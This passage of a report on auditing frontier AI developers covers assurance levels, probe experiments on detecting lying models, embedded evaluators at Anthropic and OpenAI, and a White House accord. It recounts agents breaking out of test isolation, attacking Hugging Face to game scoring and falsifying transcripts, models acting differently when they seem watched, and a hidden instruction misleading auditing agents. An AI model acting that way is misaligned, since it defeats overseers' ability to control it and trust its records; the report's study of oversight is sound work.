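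The paper's most direct evidence that outsiders help comes from government testing. Institutes in Britain and the United States examined models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. These results do not show how much harm the problems would have caused or whether the companies would have found them anyway.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

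- **Misuse:** people use a system to do harm, for example in a cyberattack.
- **Unintended behaviour:** the system does something nobody wanted, such as permanently deleting important files.
- **Information security:** someone steals or tampers with a model, or steals users' data.
- **Emergent social phenomena:** harm develops from the way people interact with AI, as when a user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

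Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The list covered every case that involved frontier AI and serious harm. It leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Those changes are much harder to trace to one company's decisions, but leaving them out means an auditor could approve a company that contributed heavily to them.

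An accurate audit of one model can miss risks in how the company uses that model and in its other models and systems. The company may have riskier models than the one it submitted, or may change the submitted model's instructions after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may cause harm once it can use other software. An auditor who finds that a public product is well defended also learns little about the security of the servers where the company trains its models.

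For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's AI systems, computing hardware and decision-making together. Hardware matters because unexplained use of computing power could mean the company is training an undisclosed model.

### The four levels

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
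| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company says about itself | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; decision and incident records; staff from several departments | The samples are representative and nobody is deliberately deceiving the auditor | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules on this occasion |
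| 3, high | Several years | All models in full; training data; any process or decision; continuous records of computing use | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus records that reveal tampering, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

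Auditors at the two lower levels look mainly for mistakes and carelessness, while those at the two higher levels also look for deliberate deception. The levels measure confidence in an auditor's conclusion, not how safe a company is, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They acknowledge that a level 1 review would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples.

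The authors consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. The main obstacle is that the auditor would have to show that the company is not hiding anything important, which for level 4 might mean taking chips apart to look for tampering. The authors suggest that the United States and China might one day need such audits to check each other's compliance with an arms control agreement.

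They roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. The largest developers could easily afford this, but the authors accept that even a basic audit might deter a small start-up from launching a product.

The proposal also has a large gap because it is designed for "closed-weight" models, which stay on servers that the developer controls or approves. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so an audit of the developer provides much less information about how people will use it.

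### One claim at each level

Suppose a company claims that it protects its model weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. This example does not come from Brundage and colleagues, but their levels would support roughly these conclusions.

1. **Level 1.** The auditor reads the security policy and asks a manager who can reach the weights. It can report that it saw nothing to contradict the claim. Its tests of the chatbot are no help, because they do not show where the company stores the weights or who has copied them.
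2. **Level 2.** The auditor checks a sample of access records and has specialists try to break into some of the servers. It might discover that a former employee still has a working password. If it finds nothing, it can say that the controls it sampled worked, but it may have missed a poorly guarded copy in a customer's data centre.
3. **Level 3.** The auditor checks the controls on every copy it knows about and monitors them for years. It can say that they worked throughout and that it found no sign of theft. It still relies on the monitoring equipment, which a skilled intruder might have compromised.
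4. **Level 4.** Separate teams inspect the hardware without warning, use records that nobody can secretly alter, and offer rewards to employees who report a theft. They can say that they would probably have detected a theft even if the company had tried to hide it.

Even level 4 assurance cannot prove that nobody has taken the weights, since one employee with a memory stick may be able to copy them. Thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. Ordinary security audits are well established, but Brundage and colleagues say methods for checking how well companies protect model weights are much less developed.

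### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

Companies resist giving auditors deep access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much such access helps. In its experiments, the auditor is a small neural network, called a probe, trained on examples whose answers the researchers already know.

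The researchers varied the probe's access to the model's internals, the amount of data it received, and its size, which they used as a proxy for computing power. They tested every combination to see which ones worked equally well. This shows whether an auditor who cannot get more of one resource can make up for it with more of another.

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. At the lowest level of access, the probe had access only to the model's final answer. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the answer, then the hidden layers one by one, starting with the one nearest the answer.

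The first experiment was a fairness audit of 1,650 small models. The probe used between 4 and 100 queries to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. With all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends entirely on the model's answers. So an auditor checking hiring software for bias would probably learn more from data on extra applicants than from the software's inner workings.

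Access mattered much more for detecting manipulation. In this test on about 1,500 small models, a dishonest developer answered some of the auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the probe by how often it rated a faked response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only final answers scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. Full access raised the average to about 0.69, still a weak result.

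The third experiment tested whether a probe could detect when a language model was lying. It used four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and the scores work in the same way.

| Conversations available to the auditor | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Seeing one hidden layer helped more than having 30 times as many conversations. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so a company might be able to show an auditor one layer and keep the rest secret. But for Mistral, one of the four models, deeper layers kept helping.

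However, the probes were trained on models that had been told to lie. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds of lies. On one kind, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Training on more data often lowered scores on these other lies, perhaps because the probes had learned the details of one kind of lie. Auditors will often be looking for lies that nobody has collected examples of, so 0.67 is probably a better guide to how well a probe works in practice.

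Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should set access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. Their results support this but cover only three tasks, two of them on very small models. The researchers did not test access to staff or company records, which an auditor would need to check a claim about stolen weights.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none. This is an exaggeration, and accounting standards treat what staff say as the weakest kind of evidence. But auditors need staff to explain which documents matter, and can then use those documents to check what the staff said.

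Even full access may not show how a model behaves with ordinary users. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this would not reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor could use such samples to check whether test results are realistic, and still run tests designed to find new problems.

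### Protecting secrets during an audit

Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, where a small team studies a rival's secrets in a closed room and takes no part in business decisions. AI auditors could work on the company's premises, use monitored computers and divide the most sensitive material among several people. The company should not be able to see the auditor's test questions, because it could train the model to answer them.

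Some of these risks may have technical solutions. A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that lets an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else, but this still takes too much computation for large models.

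FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods at a workshop in May 2026, where practical constraints were a recurring theme. For now, companies that want deeper audits will mostly have to rely on contracts and careful vetting of auditors.

### When AI agents help with the audit

The higher assurance levels depend on continuous automated monitoring, so AI may do part of the auditor's work. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate the risk of running that AI on the same model as the system it checks. In their example, an AI agent compares a company's orders, invoices and delivery records. A supplier's note contains a hidden instruction that makes the agent ignore a mismatch. The company's internal auditors use a second agent to check the first, but because it runs on the same model, the instruction will probably mislead it too.

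Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90 percent of the first agent's misses come from weaknesses that the two agents share, so the second agent catches only about 10 percent of what the first one missed. If the internal team reports 60 percent of what it finds, only 5.9 percent of the missed faults become known. The team would also miss every case in which an employee altered the logs, because it cannot detect the change.

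They compare this with an outside firm that uses a different supplier's model, a simple rule-based program and tamper-evident records. Under their assumptions, the firm would report 77 to 90 percent of the missed faults, depending on the type. These figures come from modelling rather than real audits, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Adding more agents helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* reviewers have a correlation of *r*, the reviewers are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand agents are equivalent to fewer than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent ones, so using several suppliers doesn't fully solve the problem.

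Under the proposal, an audit would get a low grade for independence if either side refused to disclose which model it uses. A named person with the authority to withhold approval should sign the final opinion. Each important record should also state what it covers, because a digital signature would show that nobody had altered the record, but not that it was complete. One company that checked 3,413 web addresses found 74 cases where its software had stopped reading at a size limit.

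### Independence when experts are scarce

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the audit team to disclose theirs. They also want limits on auditors selling consulting to companies they audit, and a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

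These rules would exclude many of the people best qualified to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Many other experts own shares in AI companies, and Kahn reports that those companies often hire away qualified people with lucrative offers.

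Brundage told Kahn that "dream teams" could combine people from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, safety non-profits and universities. Chiodo argues that such teams need someone to match each role on the development team, which is a demanding standard. The paper also suggests that someone who has recently left an AI company could do a narrow technical task in an audit led by someone else. This is a reasonable compromise if the lead auditor understands the work well enough to challenge it. Brundage and colleagues think there could be enough auditors for broad coverage at the lower levels, but not if every frontier developer wanted the highest level.

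Payment creates another conflict of interest. The proposal allows companies to pay for their own audits below level 3 and requires someone else to pay from level 3 upwards. The audits it recommends now could therefore still have the payment arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, customers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator as possible alternatives. They do not choose between them, but want progress by the end of 2026.

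The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. Companies then couldn't choose their auditor or threaten to stop paying it. The main weakness is that joining would be voluntary, so the companies that most need an audit could stay out. According to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have also made federal agencies more open to political influence, which could be a problem for the new body.

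Paying auditors differently would not make them independent if the developer could still cut off their access. Adan and colleagues studied 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa and three international testing exercises. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computers, funding or model access were at most partially independent. These projects were very different from an audit of a large American developer, but the developer's auditor would face the same problem if it needed the company's permission to test the next model. A fee pool should therefore come with a legal or contractual right of access.

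### Overseeing the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want two further safeguards. An accreditation scheme would test auditors' basic knowledge and offer specialist qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. The other safeguard is a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects US financial auditors. It would set standards with government approval, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. It could also have a second team repeat an audit with the same access as the first. Several governments would help appoint its board, and many board members would come from outside the AI and audit industries, to limit political and commercial influence.

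Brundage and colleagues accept that this body, unlike the PCAOB, would not yet have a set of agreed rules for judging audits. Existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy but specify little about what it must contain. An auditor might therefore establish with great confidence that a company follows its policy, even if that policy is weak.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR, Transluce and AVERI, has published a first standard for how outside evaluations should work. It requires, for example, that an evaluator's pay not depend on the result. The standard is useful, but it does not specify how safe a model has to be, and the evaluators helped write the rules for their own work.

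Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If they often disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the oversight body should clarify the criteria before it punishes anyone for a wrong answer. But agreement would not prove the auditors right, because they may all use the same flawed test.

Auditors may also avoid the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits. A developer could sue over an honest report that lowered its share price. The paper recommends legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, with limits so that someone is still liable if the system causes harm.

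Buyers, investors and insurers could press developers to accept audits before any law requires them, but this pressure would not reach every developer. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise selling products and so has no customers who could insist on an audit.

### Conclusions that expire

AI companies change their systems so often that an audit report can be out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to specify the model version, safety settings and type of use it covers. If any of these changes significantly, the approval would lapse or drop to a lower grade until the auditor has checked the new version. Similarly, in aviation, a company that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval.

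The proposal combines regular governance reviews with extra ones after a serious incident or a new release, like the internal audit schedule that Gomez and colleagues suggest. It adds software that would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest, such as the system's answers and settings. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have since allowed to work inside their companies may notice some changes sooner than a visiting team would.

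The hardest part is deciding which changes to a system should cancel its approval, and nobody has yet agreed on a rule. Cancelling it after every small update would leave few systems with a valid approval for long and waste auditors' scarce time on trivial changes. But if only a new model cancelled it, a company could give an approved chatbot access to a customer's bank account without another check.

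Auditors also need to know when a system has changed. They can sometimes tell from a model's answers that its weights have changed, but Brundage and colleagues found little research on detecting new instructions or safety filters this way. Unless auditors have continuous access to a system's settings, they will often depend on the company to report changes that would cancel the approval.

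## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, a workspace in its offices and access similar to that of its own employees. In November OpenAI made narrower agreements with METR and three other organisations. Evaluators who work inside a company can see changes to its models without waiting for a report, although the company still decides whether they can stay.

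Both plans date from 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down and to let embedded evaluators verify that they had done so. The same day, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised outside researchers "employee level" access.

### What the evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies this access by saying that evaluators can examine material the company cannot publish and report their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues justify outside audits in much the same way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team uses company equipment and internal tools.

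*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them. Anthropic's earlier terms allowed a veto. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a METR review that began under those terms, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication. The reviewers saw a single internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The new terms are still better, because a company is most likely to veto a report that damages it.

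OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes the pilot's terms in detail and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares this pilot with METR's work at Anthropic and with Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

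| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, and selected tests and records | Limited by agreed rules |
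| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can redact non-public information; no results on models used only inside OpenAI | Apollo Research may explain its working conditions and their limits |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction, because an internal OpenAI model was the main one involved in a break-in at another company in July. Transluce will have access to at least one internal model, but the public will learn only about released ones.

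OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers will at least be able to tell whether Transluce had enough access to challenge a favorable result.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo Research has since said OpenAI narrowed its pilot, and adds that the limits could prevent a definitive finding. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow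 their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### Who pays, and who can demand a fix

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR also refuses payment for such assessments as standard policy, though it accepts free use of the companies' models.

Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Until such funding exists, Accenture has the same reason to please its client that Gujarat's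 pollution auditors had. It also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with developers.

Transluce's published terms don't give it the power to make OpenAI fix anything. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the full, unredacted report, so people with authority over the company can choose to act on information the public doesn't see.

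### Which of this is an audit

Most of this work is evaluation. Apollo Research will look for attempts by models to undermine their controls, but has not said what result would count as a pass. Transluce's work comes closer to auditing an internal control, because it covers the alignment tests that OpenAI relies on to detect dangerous behaviour. But Transluce has not said what standard those tests must meet.

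METR has generally avoided calling its work auditing, but one of its reviews of Anthropic fits the definition fairly well. Anthropic had set a threshold meant to give early warning of danger, and METR judged whether Anthropic's models had crossed it and published a conclusion. But Anthropic set the criterion itself, as a company would in the internal audits that Google researchers proposed in 2020.

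With employee-like access, METR could go further and check whether staff followed Anthropic's release rules over a whole year, which would be an audit of operating effectiveness. The first reports did not attempt this. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can verify whether it keeps its safety commitments.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks talk of auditing is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A model can score well on an alignment test because it learned to beat the test during training. The proposed AI Assurance Levels would not solve this, because they do not define what counts as safe.

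### Six days investigating the Hugging Face breach

An earlier investigation at OpenAI gives some idea of what outsiders can learn on a company's premises. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research study how the agents had behaved. On 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

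OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared service and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score.

The isolation design was flawed because the shared service did not keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI's other controls did not stop the attack in time either. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, but they went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

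Some agents also falsified the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts and could not rule out subtler cases. Auditors normally trust records more than interviews, on the assumption that the system under examination cannot edit the records.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits totaling six days. At first they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, and they traced a random sample of 100 messages to check how much was missing. Each return visit led them to expand and revise their report considerably. For example, they had first mistaken the name of an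 important agent for the name of a project phase.

The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing, mostly because many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. AI agents did much of the reading, though the investigators considered them significantly less reliable than human researchers. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the agents under investigation, so they may have shared some of the same blind spots, a problem Ghanem and Al-Bander warn about.

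Even so, they could reconstruct how the agents organised themselves and why they attacked. The attack seemed aimed more at understanding how the automated scoring worked than at stealing the answers. Some agents joined in even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their assigned task. An outsider with access only to OpenAI's finished products could not have learned this.

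METR had previously described what a thorough investigation of this kind would need, according to The Decoder.

| Access that METR recommends | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI had locked away |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering the vast majority of the relevant agents |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
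| Searches of the training data | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | None, for the same reason |

The agreed scope also excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the security breach extended, and how good OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were. An auditor of internal controls would have started with these questions. The public got a detailed independent account of what the agents did, but has to rely on OpenAI's account of what went wrong with the controls and whether the repairs work.

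OpenAI drew on the investigation in its own report. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported slowing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to improve safety. It is unclear how much the investigators contributed to the slowdown, because the breach and other incidents would have put pressure on both companies anyway. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt tighter security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

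### The first findings from inside Anthropic

METR published the first results from its new access on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI development at the company. Amodei had named this acceleration as his main reason for wanting the industry to slow down.

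In August, Anthropic told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Most of the METR staff involved thought that progress on well-specified tasks had probably doubled in speed.

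The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower figure. METR could correct that impression because it had seen the private report.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These conclusions are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. METR's view does not bind Anthropic, but the company now has to defend its reading of its rule in public.

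### Friends in the office

Embedded evaluators may come to sympathise with the people they are supposed to criticise. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks "really become part of the company". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

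METR's record so far suggests some willingness to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. It criticised the small sample and the framing of a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. But METR wrote that review from outside, and its November reports came only weeks after its team moved into Anthropic's offices. Neither the review nor the reports show how willing the same people will be to criticise Anthropic after two years there.

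In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR was too close to the company even before the move. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. That may be right, but there are too few experts to apply such strict rules to AI audits. Anthropic could reduce the problem by rotating the team and giving several organisations the same access. OpenAI's arrangements include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

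METR can raise money more easily than it can replace lost access to AI companies. Its funding update of August 2026 reports commitments of around $71 million raised in six months. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. This pressure would exist even without friendships between investigators and staff, because OpenAI was free to refuse the next request. A law that guaranteed access after a serious incident, as accident investigators have in aviation, would remove much of the pressure.

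### What redactions hide

Chiodo also objects to letting a company redact reports at all. He says a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei's essay limits redactions to security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, and rules out hiding findings for being unfavourable. Edwards is not reassured and expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

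The November assessment gives both sides some support. METR could state its main conclusions freely, including the unwelcome ones, so Chiodo's verdict is too harsh. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, but a company worried about the pace of AI could also call it a safety reason, and no technical test can distinguish the two.

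METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they still cannot check METR's reasoning. This matters more here than in an audit of something like late signatures, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team with the same access could check METR's interpretation without exposing Anthropic's secrets to competitors.

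Some secrecy is reasonable, because evaluators can be attacked too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March thieves stole a key to the account it uses for public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. This risk is lower when evaluators work on the company's own equipment, as the embedded teams do, so the case for limiting what they may see is weaker.

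### How far evaluators resemble bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners, who work for long periods inside the banks they supervise. The comparison fits the daily work, since both groups see internal records, talk to staff and can follow decisions as managers make them.

Bank examiners work for a government agency that has a legal right to inspect the bank and can order it to change. Gyges points out that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR does have the advantage that it can publish its findings, while bank examiners in the United States mostly keep theirs confidential. If Anthropic ignored a warning or ended the arrangement, METR could say so publicly, and customers, investors and regulators could respond.

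Legal power alone would not be enough. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve later concluded that they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank's managers knew about the findings, but the public did not. An AI evaluator with a legal right to stay and the freedom to publish would be stronger than METR or a bank examiner is now. Anthropic says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, even with outside evaluators.

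### Models that respond to who is asking

Better access does not help much if a model behaves differently for the people who test it. In Transluce's August 2026 experiment, models were more cautious with users who appeared to work for AI companies, though the overall effect, which included this caution, was small on average. The models also reasoned at greater length and more critically with these users. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models, which makes the effect harder to detect.

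This problem may especially affect embedded evaluators. They use company equipment on company premises, so a model that detects its surroundings could well mistake them for employees, with whom the models were more careful.

A small average difference can still distort an audit. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 2 percent of tasks for ordinary users, but only 1 percent when the user seems to work for an AI company. The gap is one percentage point, but an evaluator who looks like an employee would report half the true rate, and running more tests would not correct the error.

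If the evaluator instead ran 5,000 tests under each identity, they would expect about 100 violations with the ordinary user and 50 with the employee, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison works only if the model responds as though the identities were real, and the results apply only to those two identities.

A model's awareness of being tested causes a similar problem. OpenAI researchers write that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests that rely on a model's behaviour. They found that o3 and later OpenAI models reasoned more about features of their situation, such as being tested, as reinforcement learning went on.

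Records of real work may be more informative than tests, and embedded evaluators are well placed to get them. Apollo Research plans to look for misbehaviour in models that OpenAI staff are using. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face expected an automated reader to check their transcripts, and some spent days looking for ways to fake what it would see. An evaluator who finds no violations should therefore report who the model appeared to be dealing with, whether it showed signs of expecting to be checked, and whether it could have altered the records.

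## The White House accord of September 2026

METR works inside Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six American companies promised outside checks in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Donald Trump. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to systems that outperform people.

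The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It creates no new legal requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

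### Four layers borrowed from finance

Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that the company fixes the problems found.
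3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both the internal and external auditors. It has to ensure that the company fixes the problems.

Listed companies control their financial reporting in much the same way. The internal team does the job of internal audit in the three lines model. The external auditor resembles the auditor who tests financial controls under section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the board committee resembles an audit committee. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the six companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had promised to.

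The accord adopts fewer of the safeguards that surround these layers in finance. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the audit committee appoints the outside auditor and sets its pay, so managers are not supposed to choose who audits them. The auditor follows a detailed public standard, investors can read the opinion, and the PCAOB inspects the auditor's files. Mascellino's account of the accord mentions none of these arrangements. Without them, a company could set up all four layers and still let its chief executive pick the auditor, agree the criteria in private and keep the report confidential.

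### One fault, followed through the layers

Suppose one of the six companies has 400 isolated test environments where AI agents practise hacking dummy targets. The company forbids them to connect to the internet. An engineer opens a connection in one environment to download software and forgets to close it.

Faults like this have already caused harm. Mascellino writes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

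| Layer | Who could detect the open connection | Who must fix it | Who learns of it | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Security staff who watch outgoing traffic | The engineers who run the environment | Those engineers and the security staff | Staff dismiss the alert, or close the connection and record nothing |
| Internal team | Staff who retest the isolation rule | The same engineers, while the team checks the repair | Managers and the board committee | The environment is missing from the team's list, or managers play down the finding |
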